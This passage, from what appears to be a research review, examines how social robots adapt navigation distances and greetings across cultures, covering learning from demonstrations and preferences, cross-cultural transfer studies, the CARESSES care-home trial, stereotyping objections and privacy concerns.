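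Both sides therefore want to keep the concept of culture and accept that it has no single definition. They disagree mainly about how much harm it does to use nationality as a substitute. The harm depends partly on how quickly a robot corrects a wrong guess. A mistake that lasts two seconds does little harm, but someone who passes the robot once on the street may never get the chance to correct its guess.

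The defence also relies on the assumption that starting from culture saves time, which the reviewers say future research should test. Based on the distances that Eresha and colleagues measured, starting from culture would improve the robot's initial distance by about 2 cm.

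## Whether behaviour learned from one group suits another

A robot can learn how to behave from data about people instead of guessing a distance from someone's nationality. The people in the data usually live near the laboratory that collected it, but the robot may work somewhere else. The question of transfer is whether behaviour learned from one group of people suits another. A population shift is a difference between the people a system was trained or tested on and the people it meets in use.

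### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a robot copies someone who already does the task well. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, had four people steer two robots by joystick among pedestrians at the University of Texas at Austin, for 8.7 hours and 25 miles in all. The simplest way to learn from such recordings, behaviour cloning, has four steps:

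1. A person drives the robot while it records its sensor readings and the driver's commands.
2. A neural network takes in the readings from one moment and predicts the driver's command.
3. Training software compares the prediction with the real command and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It often minimises the average squared error, which penalises one large error more than several small ones.
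4. After many rounds, the robot uses the network's predictions as its own commands.

The robot therefore picks up its drivers' habits, including personal ones. Karnan and colleagues took 16 drives by two of the drivers along the same road and trained another network to identify the driver from ten seconds of data. It was right 74.48% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The test used only four of the drives, so the network may have relied partly on how busy the road was on a particular day. But if two people on one campus do drive differently, four drivers can't represent the manners of Americans, let alone those of people in other cultures.

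Demonstrations also don't record how pedestrians felt. If a driver steers the robot too close to people and nobody complains, the robot learns to do the same. The drivers in Austin walked about two metres behind the robot, so pedestrians may have reacted partly to them and might treat a robot on its own differently.

For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023), Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues had 13 people walk wearing a helmet fitted with sensors, which avoided the expense of driving robots around. Their dataset, MuSoHu, contains about 20 hours of walking at George Mason University and around Washington, DC. A robot can learn from it how people pass one another, but people may not want a robot to come as close as another pedestrian does.

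### Learning from choices

Preference learning means training a system on people's choices or ratings so that it produces the behaviour they favour. For example, people might see a robot stop at 60 cm and at 80 cm and say which they prefer. Training software then looks for scores that explain their choices. A common method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

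P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two behaviours. If the scores are equal, people choose each behaviour half the time. If A scores one point more, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, about 95%. The software picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the robot then chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

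With one set of scores for everybody, the formula can give the same result for mild agreement and strong disagreement. If 70% of the choices favour 80 cm over 60 cm, 80 cm scores 0.85 points higher, whether everyone leans slightly towards it or 70% of people insist on it and the rest insist on 60 cm. In the second case, a robot that keeps 80 cm away will annoy 30% of people every time.

How researchers collect preferences also matters. Stratton and colleagues, who ran the block-carrying experiment in Michigan and Toulouse, criticise earlier work on robot navigation for collecting preferences online from people who were never in a room with the robot. They asked their participants for ratings straight after each encounter, so that other researchers could use the ratings to train robots.

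A robot can also learn a model of personal space. Yang, Kachel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data*, turned personal space into a penalty that the robot weighs when it plans a path. The size of that space still depends on whose data the model learned from.

### When a minority is in the training data

Suppose a robot learns a single stopping distance from 1,000 people. The ideal is 86 cm for 900 of them and 66 cm for the other 100, roughly the German and Arab averages that Eresha and colleagues measured. Software that minimises the average squared error looks for the distance d that makes this as small as possible:

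0.9 × (d − 86)² + 0.1 × (d − 66)²

The answer is the weighted average, 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 66 = 84 cm. The robot is then 2 cm out for the majority and 18 cm out for the minority, who make up a tenth of the people but bear 90% of the total squared error. Other rules divide the error differently:

| What the software minimises | Distance | Error for the 900 | Error for the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 84 cm | 2 cm | 18 cm |
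| Average error | 86 cm | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| Largest error | 76 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change any of these distances. Preference learning also gives a best distance near 84 cm if people compare distances that are close together and the scores fall evenly on both sides of a single peak.

Using one setting for both groups does less harm, and the harm is harder to notice, when people within each group differ. If their preferred distances vary by about 23 cm, as in Eresha's experiment, the typical error is 23 cm for the majority and 29 cm for the minority. The overall error is 23.8 cm, compared with 23 cm if each group had its own setting, so an engineer who checked only the overall figure could miss the minority's larger error.

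Averaging can be worse for conventions, such as which side to pass on, than for distances. If half the drivers in the training data pass pedestrians 50 cm to the right and half pass them 50 cm to the left, a robot that follows the average will drive straight at them. If 90% pass on the right, the average is 40 cm to the right, which suits people who keep right but puts the robot in the way of those who keep left.

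A group that is a minority in a dataset may be the majority elsewhere. About four-fifths of the walking paths in ACME come from Singapore and Japan. A program that learned from all of them might predict that people will keep left, even in Germany, unless it could detect the local habit from how people were already walking.

### Different behaviour and different judgements

A robot can fail with new people because they behave differently around it or because they judge the same behaviour differently. Researchers need to separate these two causes.

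Suppose a robot meets a person at a doorway and can keep going or wait. If it waits, the discomfort is always 3. If it keeps going and the person steps back, the discomfort is 1 in the town where the robot learned. If neither gives way and they get stuck, the discomfort is 10. These numbers are invented.

| Town | People who step back | Discomfort of stepping back | Average if the robot keeps going | Average if it waits |
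|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it learned | 90% | 1 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Where fewer people step back | 50% | 1 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Where people resent stepping back | 90% | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |

A robot might learn to keep going in a town where people step back willingly. That would be the wrong choice in a town where fewer people step back, and also in one where people step back but resent it. A camera would soon reveal the problem where fewer people step back. Where people resent stepping back, the video would look just like video from the town where the robot learned, so its developers would have to ask people how they felt.

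#### German and Japanese pedestrians

Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, tested whether programs trained on pedestrians in one country could predict how pedestrians in the other would behave, though around cars instead of robots. They tested this in both directions, using data from 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who crossed the same simulated road in virtual-reality headsets.

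Japanese participants waited a median of 12.7 seconds before crossing, and Germans 9.5 seconds. When a virtual pedestrian led the way through a risky gap in the traffic, the median gap that Germans accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds, while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5. A program trained only on data from Germans might therefore predict that people in Tokyo will step out sooner than they do.

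Neural networks predicted most accurately which gap people in the other country would choose. They relied mainly on the same three clues in both countries: how long someone had waited, how many gaps they had let pass, and the largest gap they had missed. Simpler programs relied on different clues in each country, which may be why they transferred less well. Zhang and colleagues also found that sorting the data into clusters of similar cases improved predictions of which gaps people chose and the paths they walked. These clusters can include people from both countries, so a program doesn't have to treat each nationality as one type of pedestrian.

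This study's design works well for testing whether people behave differently, because everyone crossed the same road. But the study can't show whether Germans and Japanese would judge a vehicle's behaviour differently, because its programs only predicted what pedestrians would do.

#### One prediction model in Michigan and Toulouse

In Stratton's experiment, people in Michigan and Toulouse may have judged the same robot software differently. One version of the software predicted people's paths with a network that had learned from a single recording in ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian data. People in Michigan rated this version the least competent of the five (4.56 out of 9), while people in Toulouse rated it the most competent (5.36). Their discomfort ratings showed the same reversal.

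The reversal may have nothing to do with culture, since the robots were different and so few ratings came from Michigan. A more reliable lesson is that measurements of movement can't replace asking people. At each site, three of the five versions moved at similar speeds and distances from people, but their ratings differed considerably.

### Testing navigation models on ACME

Marpally and colleagues tested two general-purpose navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, on their recordings from five countries. Each model uses camera images to predict the next few points on a robot's path. The researchers measured how far the last point was from where the human demonstrator actually went:

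| Recordings | Where people made them | ViNT | NoMaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | Austin, Texas | 0.46 m | 0.79 m |
| MuSoHu | Around Washington, DC | 0.83 m | 1.53 m |
| ACME | United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore | 0.85 m | 1.44 m |

The two models' errors aren't directly comparable. The published angle errors imply that ViNT predicts five points and NoMaD eight, so NoMaD's last point is farther in the future and harder to predict.

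Both models had SCAND in their training data, and their errors were nearly twice as large on ACME as on SCAND. Errors were about as large on MuSoHu as on ACME, although MuSoHu, like SCAND, comes from the United States. The models evidently do worse on unfamiliar recordings even from the same country, so the new countries in ACME may not explain its larger errors. The SCAND figures may also understate the models' usual error, because the same recordings may have been in the training data.

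The MuSoHu result doesn't rule out an effect of culture. MuSoHu was recorded with cameras on people's heads, which are higher than most robots and bob with each step. This could explain the errors on MuSoHu, and foreign habits could still explain some of the errors on ACME. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) lists the region, the robot and the site as separate reasons why a result may not transfer, and all three change between SCAND and ACME.

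Crowding is another possible cause. Marpally and colleagues also tested a conventional path planner, which follows fixed geometric rules rather than learning from people. It failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, mainly because pedestrians were standing where it was supposed to go. Differences in local habits could have contributed to this only by changing where people stood. When the planner did find a path, that path was about as far from the human demonstrator's in every dataset, so crowding did not clearly make successful plans less accurate.

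The researchers could split the errors by site to narrow down the causes, since more than a quarter of ACME's robot recordings are American. One of the American sites is George Mason University, where Nguyen's team recorded part of MuSoHu. If the models did much better there with a wheeled robot than with a person wearing a helmet, the helmet would probably explain much of the error on MuSoHu. If they also did worse in Japan than at the American sites, culture would be a more plausible explanation, although the robots would still differ.

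Even a breakdown by country would test only how well the models copy human demonstrators, not whether the robot suits pedestrians. A robot could end up 85 cm from the demonstrator's position and suit the pedestrians just as well, or 10 cm from that position and offend them.

#### Predicting pedestrians

Marpally and colleagues also tested five programs that predict where pedestrians will walk. These had learned from ETH/UCY, which is small and mostly outdoors. Each program saw 3.2 seconds of someone's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds, of which only the best counted. These are the errors in the final position for the oldest and newest programs:

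| Program | ETH/UCY | All of ACME | People moving in ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.71 m | 0.80 m | 1.50 m |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.41 m | 0.59 m | 1.06 m |

The last column is the fairest comparison with ETH/UCY, where most people are moving. People who stand still to look at an exhibit are easy to predict, so they lower ACME's overall average error. Across the five programs, the error for moving people was about 1.2 metres, compared with 0.5 metres on ETH/UCY.

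A robot that misjudges people's positions by more than a metre could easily block someone it was trying to avoid. Its errors would probably be larger in practice, because it wouldn't know which of the 20 guesses was best. But these results combine every country, and ACME differs from ETH/UCY in its buildings and crowds as well as its people. They show that good scores on ETH/UCY don't guarantee good predictions elsewhere, but they don't show how much of the loss in accuracy is cultural.

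### Changing only the people, in simulation

In a simulation, researchers can change the people and keep everything else the same. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) started with 600 invented people, each with a record of traits such as patience, caution and trust in technology. A language model answered questions about how each would react to a robot. Fixed formulas then converted the answers into seven settings, including walking speed, preferred clearance and readiness to yield.

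The researchers defined eight populations, including people in a hurry, cautious people and people who distrusted robots. They tested three robot strategies with each population in the same 312 encounters, 7,488 runs in total. A reactive robot changed course only when a conflict was imminent. An early-yielding robot looked further ahead, pulled aside and waited. A reciprocal robot assumed the person would do part of the avoiding.

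| Result | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Runs that hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Runs that ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Robot's average travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |

Tan and colleagues then checked whether the better of two robot strategies with one population was still better with another. The order reversed in 8.7% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time and 25.8% of those based on pedestrians' delay. A company that measures only its robots' travel time could therefore miss how a change in population affects pedestrians.

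Early yielding was the most deferential strategy, but it delayed pedestrians more than the reciprocal strategy did, and the robot hit them about twice as often as it did with either alternative. In one comparison, Tan and colleagues gave 202 of the invented people a deadline and changed nothing else in their records. Pedestrians' delays then fell with the other two strategies but rose with early yielding. The researchers don't establish why, but perhaps a robot that had pulled aside still took up room that people in a hurry needed.

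#### How far to trust the reversals

Some of the reversals may be too small to matter. The researchers treated two strategies as tied on pedestrian delay only if their delays differed by at most 0.02 seconds. A strategy that was 0.03 seconds better with one population and 0.03 seconds worse with another therefore counted as a reversal, although no pedestrian would notice the difference. The limit for the robot's travel time was 0.05 seconds, which excluded more of these tiny differences.

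Chance may also account for some reversals, because each comparison used only three encounters with the same layout, crowding and robot speed. In a separate check, Tan and colleagues assigned the walking settings to the invented people at random. This should have removed much of the difference between the populations, but the order by pedestrian delay still reversed in 19.8% of comparisons, down from 28.4%, so the result may often have depended on which individuals were in the encounters.

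The results also depended on how walking was simulated. In a smaller set of encounters, the order by pedestrian delay reversed in 10.5% of comparisons with the main method and 35.2% with an alternative. The order by the robot's travel time reversed in about 3% of comparisons or fewer with both methods. The evidence that the order by pedestrian delay reverses more often is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

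Tan and colleagues warn that their synthetic populations shouldn't be taken as estimates of any particular city, culture or demographic group. The simulated people may also be too cooperative. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* points out that real pedestrians may deliberately block a robot, a reaction the language model could not choose. Developers can use the simulation to work out what they should measure, but not to determine which strategy would suit people in Riyadh or Toulouse.

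### A robot that moved from Japanese to German greetings

A robot that starts with the wrong group's habits can sometimes correct them. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, began with published data on how Japanese people greet one another. Their robot, ARMAR-IIIb, could bow, nod, shake hands, raise a hand or hug. It chose a greeting based on the location, the other person's sex, how well they knew each other and who ranked higher. Eighteen Germans then greeted it in a total of 30 meetings.

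After each meeting, the participant rated the robot's greeting from 1 to 5. Trovato, Do and colleagues, in *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot*, give the rule for updating the weight of that greeting in that situation:

new weight = old weight × (1 + r × l)

Here r is positive after a good rating and negative after a bad one, and l is a learning factor that gets smaller over time. If the rating was 3 or lower, the participant could also name a better greeting, and the robot multiplied that greeting's weight by 1 + l.

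Suppose a bow starts with a weight of 0.5 and a handshake with 0.3, and l is 0.5. A German gives the bow the worst rating, which makes r −1, and says she expected a handshake. The bow falls to 0.25 and the handshake rises to 0.45, so the robot will shake hands with the next person in that situation. The researchers wanted the weights to change this quickly because a foreigner doesn't need thousands of meetings to learn a greeting.

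After the 30 meetings, the robot bowed in fewer situations and shook hands in more. Its weights were closer to a set based on studies of German greetings (total squared difference 0.324) than to the Japanese set it had started with (0.636), and the difference between these two figures was statistically significant. Trovato and colleagues don't report how far apart the Japanese and German sets were at the start, so it isn't clear how much of that gap the robot closed.

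The experiment shows that a few dozen corrections can move a robot's greetings towards local ones. It doesn't show that Germans liked the final version better, because no new participants tested it. An operator also entered the details of each situation by hand, and participants who disliked a greeting could name the right one. Even with this help, 30 meetings couldn't cover all 36 combinations of place, sex, familiarity and rank used to choose a gesture.

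The Germans mostly kept to their own greetings whatever the robot did, for example by nodding or raising a hand when it bowed. A robot that recognised these replies could treat them as demonstrations and learn without a questionnaire. By contrast, *S.E.A.G.R* describes a robot that looks up a visitor's nationality in a fixed table and bows to anyone listed as Japanese. It would not update the table if a Japanese visitor held out her hand instead of bowing.

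Greetings learned in Germany might also suit some neighbouring countries. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes an experiment in which Dutch participants met one robot adapted to German culture and another adapted to Japanese culture. The results gave preliminary support to the idea that people accept a robot more readily when its culture is closer to their own. But because the experiment compared only two robots, the Dutch participants may have preferred the German version for reasons unrelated to cultural closeness.

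### What a decisive experiment would need

No published experiment appears to have trained the same robot separately on two cultural groups and then let new people from both groups meet both versions. That design would test transfer directly. Suppose researchers train one version in Germany and one in Egypt, using the same robot, room and task. New German and Egyptian participants then meet both versions without knowing which is which:

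| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each group prefers the version trained on its own group | Some of the behaviour doesn't transfer |
| Both groups prefer the same version | That version is better, perhaps because its training data were better |
| Neither group has a preference | The behaviour transfers, or the versions are too similar to tell apart |

The researchers should first check that people can tell the two versions apart. When Eresha and colleagues compared Arab and German stopping distances, many participants couldn't tell the difference.

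The experiment should also include a third version, trained on different Germans at another site, because any robot may do somewhat worse with new people, as ViNT and NoMaD did with unfamiliar American recordings. If Germans liked this version no better than the Egyptian one, the problem would be unfamiliar people or places in general rather than Egyptian habits.

The researchers could add a robot that follows the same fixed script in both countries to test whether people behave differently or judge differently. Cameras would record how Germans and Egyptians moved around it, and both groups would rate how they felt about it straight afterwards. Comparing the ratings would work best for encounters in which both groups moved in much the same way.

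The groups should be similar in age, experience with robots, and anything else that affects the task. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018) used recordings of 17 children in Japan and 18 in Serbia, all with autism, who had the same kind of therapy session with a Nao robot. The severity of autism differed significantly between the two groups, so if a program trained on the Japanese children misread the Serbian ones, severity could explain the failure as easily as culture could.

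The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose each group prefers its own version by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With about 45 people in each country, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that the groups' preferences differ. If each group preferred its own version by only a quarter of a point, they would need about 180 people in each country.

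## Robots that start from a person's cultural background

A robot can start with an expert-written profile of a cultural group instead of learning the group's manners from recordings. It treats the profile as guesses about a person and corrects them as it learns more about them. The best-developed example is CARESSES, a project on care for older people funded by the European Union and the Japanese government. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) describes national culture as a "hint" about a person's identity, which the robot should use without stereotyping them.

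### The first guesses

Specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, wrote guidelines for a Pepper robot that would look after English, Indian and Japanese people. Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2018) explain in *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* how the team turned these guidelines into a database. Some guidelines differ between groups. For example, the robot nods up and down with an English person but moves its head from side to side with an Indian person. Others are the same for everyone, such as asking before entering a bedroom. Culture affects what the robot suggests, but the robot always defers to the person's decision about what it should do.

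The database has three layers, which Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, illustrate with an invented British woman called Dorothy Smith:

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Everything the robot may need to know about, from every culture it covers | Some people do sport |
| Cultural | How likely each thing is to apply to a member of a group | A British person does sport: 0.7 |
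| Personal | What the robot has learned about this person | Dorothy Smith does sport: 0 |

The general layer is the same for all users, so the robot can accommodate an English woman who sleeps on a Japanese tatami mat. The personal layer is mostly empty at a first meeting. According to *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021), the robot fills it by asking questions and using its sensors.

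Precise statistics on people's habits are hard to find, so the team used five rough levels of likelihood: very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) and very high (0.7). Even a guess rated "very high" should be wrong for 30% of people, and one rated "high" should be wrong for 60%. The robot still tries a "high" guess first if every alternative is less likely.

The robot sets its distance in the same way. In Bruno and colleagues' example of a British profile, the person most likely prefers a long approach distance, so the robot starts there. It can then ask, "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?"

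### How a person's answers change the guesses

The robot asks next about the most likely thing it hasn't yet covered, but it settles general questions before detailed ones. For instance, it asks whether someone eats breakfast before asking whether she has green tea with it. A clear yes sets the personal value to 1, a clear no sets it to 0, and an answer such as "sometimes" puts it in between. Sgorbissa and colleagues give the example of Mrs Chaterjee, an invented Indian woman. Her cultural profile has love stories at 0.4 and bridge at 0.1, but she dislikes love stories and loves bridge, so her personal values become 0 for love stories and 1 for bridge.

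One answer can also change the robot's guesses about other things, because the robot keeps a probability for each culture and updates it after every answer. Bruno and colleagues describe an Italian woman in Alto Adige, a German-speaking province of northern Italy. The robot might start by treating her as 70% likely to fit the Italian profile and 30% likely to fit the German one. Suppose it then learns that she celebrates Pentecost Monday, a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy. If 70% of Germans and 5% of Italians celebrate it (invented figures), the probability of the German profile becomes

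(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

If the same percentages of Germans and Italians eat ham for breakfast, the robot's estimate of the probability that she does rises from about 25% to 61%, even though nobody has mentioned ham.

A robot that starts from a person's cultural background can ask fewer questions, but it can replace one stereotype with another. Sgorbissa and colleagues demonstrated such a robot with Kabir, a fictional Indian man. The robot greeted him with Namaste, a slight bow with the palms together, and brought up traditional Indian clothes. When Kabir talked about wearing a kimono, the robot took this and his hobbies as signs of Japanese tastes and later asked him about Japanese breakfasts.

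### A greeting that goes wrong

The nursing specialists also wrote model scenes for the developers. In one, which Bruno and colleagues reproduce, Pepper meets an Indian Hindu woman called Mrs Chakrabarti:

1. She says hello. Pepper recognises her sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with Namaste.
2. Pepper asks for her full name and then calls her by her first name, Purnima. She goes quiet and looks annoyed, because many older Indians find this disrespectful.
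3. Pepper notices her expression, calls her "Auntie", repeats the Namaste with a slight bow and apologises.
4. She says that she usually prays at this time. Pepper moves back a little as she stands up and asks whether it may go with her.
5. She agrees. Pepper offers its shoulder for her hand, because it knows that she has difficulty walking, and leads her to her prayer table.

The Namaste and the rule about first names come from the cultural layer, while her difficulty with walking and the position of the table come from the personal layer, which relatives and carers can fill in beforehand. Pepper also handles touch carefully by offering its shoulder and letting her decide whether to take it.

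The scene shows the designers' goal, not how the robot performed. To repair the mistake, the robot has to recognize annoyance in someone's face, which is difficult for a robot. In the demonstration with Kabir, the system did not yet use his reaction to the greeting.

### Whether the profile saves questions

Bruno and colleagues tested the method without a robot. They asked 124 Italians and 35 Germans to answer 122 online questions about eating, sport, holidays and behaviour towards other people. They ran the program on the recorded answers and counted how many questions it needed to find everything a person had said yes to. One version skipped the detailed questions on a topic if the person had said no to the general one. It found half of the yes answers with less than half as many questions as a program that asked in random order. It missed some yes answers for most people, because they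 had said no to a general question but yes to a detailed one on the same topic.

Random order is a weak baseline, since it makes the program as likely to ask an Italian about the Japanese emperor's birthday as about coffee. The program also needed clearly fewer questions than random order when it started with no information about nationality or with the wrong nationality, so much of the reduction came from learning from people's answers. Knowing the right nationality reduced the number of questions further for Italians but made little difference for Germans, many of whom had lived in Italy.

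### The care-home trial

In 2019 the project tried the robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 33 residents who completed the trial. Fifteen identified mainly with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and 3 with Japanese culture. The 33 residents were 82 years old on average, and 22 were women.

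The researchers randomly assigned residents to a Pepper robot with the full cultural system, a Pepper with a limited version, or their usual care without a robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. They could talk to it, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives. Neither these residents nor the care staff knew which version each resident had.

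| Group | People | Emotional wellbeing, before and after (0–100, higher is better) | Loneliness, before and after (8–32, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cultural robot | 12 | 83.0 → 89.3 | 14.9 → 14.3 |
| Limited robot | 11 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 18.8 → 17.2 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 → 67.6 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the full cultural robot than with usual care (p = .019). It was also better when they combined the two robot groups (p = .031). They found no significant effect on loneliness or physical health.

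The mental health of residents who used the cultural robot did not improve significantly, and their overall score barely changed, from 77.6 to 78.4. They differed significantly from the residents without a robot mainly because the residents without one got worse. *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020), a press release from Middlesex University, one of the partners, therefore overstates the result when it describes a "significant improvement" in the mental health of residents who used the robot.

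#### The effect of culture and the effect of a robot

Comparing the full and limited robots roughly separates the two effects. Compared with usual care, the change in emotional wellbeing was 21.5 points better with the full cultural robot and 15.9 points better with the limited one. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore appeared without the full cultural system. Based on these averages, cultural adaptation could account for at most the remaining 5.6 points.

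Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between the two robots. The results closest to significance were for overall mental health (p = .065) and for how far emotional problems limited daily activities (p = .066). The first result is uncertain because the same figure appears in the article's text as a comparison of the two robots and in a table as a comparison with usual care.

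These results don't rule out a benefit from cultural adaptation. With groups of 12 and 11 people, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. At the end, residents' average ratings of their robot's cultural competence were 22.4 out of 28 for the full version and 21.3 for the limited one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the limited robot to 4 points in favour of the full one.

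Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the limited robot guessed at random instead of being culturally neutral. It might bow to an English resident and ask whether he liked sumo wrestling or Bollywood films. If residents had done better with the full version, it could have been because good guesses help or because bad guesses annoy people. The limited robot also had less to talk about and did not use one answer to guess at others. A fairer comparison would use a robot that has just as much to say, greets everyone with a plain "hello" and asks what they enjoy.

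The benefit of having any robot is uncertain too. The usual-care group had only ten people, and the spread of their wellbeing scores more than doubled during the trial, so a few residents who became much unhappier may have pulled the average down. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. Residents with a robot also got extra attention from researchers, who trained them and stayed nearby. Giving another group the same attention and a tablet with the same videos and calls would show how much the robot itself contributed.

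In the trial, the researchers placed Pepper within three feet (about 90 cm) of each resident, who could then say how close it should be. The trial provides no evidence on the best distance for each culture. The robot turned to face people but, for safety, did not follow them around.

### Greetings adjusted for culture and mood

The greeting robot in *S.E.A.G.R* (July 2026) is much simpler than CARESSES and does not revise its guesses. Its designers had conferences in mind, where visitors wear badges and have already given their nationality. The robot greets people in four steps:

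1. A sensor checks that the visitor is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away.
2. A camera reads the badge, and the software looks up the visitor's nationality and the greeting that goes with it. Indians get a Namaste, Germans and Brazilians an invitation to shake hands, and French and Nigerian visitors a nod. If the badge has no match, the robot nods and says hello.
3. The software estimates from the visitor's face whether they are relaxed, neutral or stressed.
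4. The robot makes the gesture at full size for a relaxed visitor, at 85% for a neutral one and at 65% for a stressed one. It shortens the gesture's duration by the same proportion.

For a stressed Japanese visitor, the robot would reduce its bow from 40 degrees to 26 and from two seconds to 1.3. The designers want to avoid intruding on someone who is upset. But Bruno and colleagues mention a Toyota director who bowed longer and deeper than usual when he apologised for a recall, and a visitor who knows that convention might take a short, shallow bow as a lack of respect. Robots therefore can't always adjust for mood and culture separately, because making a gesture smaller can mean different things for different gestures.

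The range of distances is the same for every nationality. The designers describe it as consistent with Hall's social zone, but it starts near the inner edge of his personal zone.

The designers built a prototype from a webcam, a distance sensor, a small controller and motors for the head and arms. They chose the distances and percentages by judgement, with some guidance from earlier research. They have not tested the prototype with users and acknowledge that the framework is not validated, so there is no evidence yet that visitors would prefer these greetings to a plain "hello".

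### The stereotyping objection

Apart from the wider doubts about nationality as a measure of culture, there is a more direct objection to robots that start from a cultural profile. It has three premises:

1. The robot has to infer a person's origin or ask about it.
2. Inferences about origin are often wrong.
3. People may resent a robot that treats them as members of a group, even if it has picked the right group.

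Any robot that chooses a cultural profile for someone needs to know that person's background, though the robot doesn't have to ask for it. Residents in the CARESSES trial told the researchers which culture they mainly identified with, and *S.E.A.G.R* relies on registration forms. Asking can also cause offence. "Where are you from?" may suggest to a woman born in Leicester that she doesn't belong there. Asking "How would you like me to greet you?" avoids this and gets the robot a more useful answer.

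The second premise is strongest when a robot judges by appearance. A woman in a sari may be Bangladeshi or Sri Lankan, and a Muslim woman may not want a Namaste. Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when most people don't belong to the group. Suppose 40 of 1,000 visitors are Japanese, and a robot recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the others for Japanese. It will bow to 36 Japanese visitors and 48 others, so most of its bows will be mistakes. *S.E.A.G.R* deliberately avoids guessing from appearance, unlike the robot in the scene with Mrs Chakrabarti.

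There is little direct evidence for the third premise. *S.E.A.G.R* raises the concern that a machine performing a bow or a Namaste could seem patronising. In the CARESSES trial, however, residents whose robot guessed at random rated its cultural sensitivity at 5.3 out of 7 after two weeks, compared with 5.2 for the full version, so they apparently didn't resent its odd questions much. But they had all volunteered to spend time with a robot, and people who dislike such questions may have been among the many who declined.

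The CARESSES designers reply that the profile is only a starting guess. Bruno and colleagues argue that a stereotype treats what is true of most people as true of everyone, while their profile gives only a likelihood and lets each person differ from it. They add that a robot with no cultural knowledge would need a long and tedious set-up. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that the robot's assumptions about people are fixed, but a weaker answer to the third premise, because an Indian woman asked about Bollywood hears only the question, not the likelihood of 0.7 it was based on.

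#### Three difficult cases

A migrant may have the habits of her new country. In Bruno and colleagues' test, the program generally did better with Germans living in Italy when it started from the Italian profile. The German profile was the wrong starting point for them, but the program could correct it over the many questions it had left to ask. Starting from a cultural profile and correcting it this way therefore works fairly well for a migrant who lives with the robot, and better still if she can choose the profile herself.

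The software handles mixed backgrounds less well. It can give someone a 70% chance of being Italian and a 30% chance of being German, but it treats them as mutually exclusive. If a woman with an Italian mother and a German father celebrates Pentecost Monday, the robot lowers its estimate that she has Italian habits, although she may have both Italian and German ones. What she tells the robot directly stays correct, but its guesses about her other habits may be wrong. In a household with several cultures, the robot also needs a separate profile for each person and has to recognise who is speaking, and it still has to choose one greeting when it greets everyone at once.

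Choosing a greeting by nationality fails for a visitor who wants to follow local customs. Suppose an Indian engineer at a conference in Berlin wants to shake hands like everyone else. *S.E.A.G.R* would correctly identify her nationality from her badge and greet her with a Namaste, which may be how she greets people in India but isn't what she wants in Berlin. Even a robot that revised its guesses could correct this only at a second meeting. The designers suggest letting visitors choose a greeting when they register, or starting with a neutral greeting and adapting to the response.

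### Privacy and the law

A robot may infer a person's origin without asking about it. In more than 85% of Bruno and colleagues' tests, the program ended up favouring the person's declared nationality based on answers about subjects such as breakfast and holidays. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022), which describes a later version of the model, adds that the robot can update its estimates from what it observes as well as from conversation. Starting without a profile therefore doesn't protect someone's privacy if the software still estimates their culture in the background.

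The personal layer can be even more sensitive. Mrs Chakrabarti's would record when she prays, where her prayer table is and that she has trouble walking. Relatives can also add information, so a son might enter "Hindu" for a mother who gave up Hinduism years ago. Sgorbissa and colleagues' system also used online services to recognise speech, so other companies may process what people say in their bedrooms.

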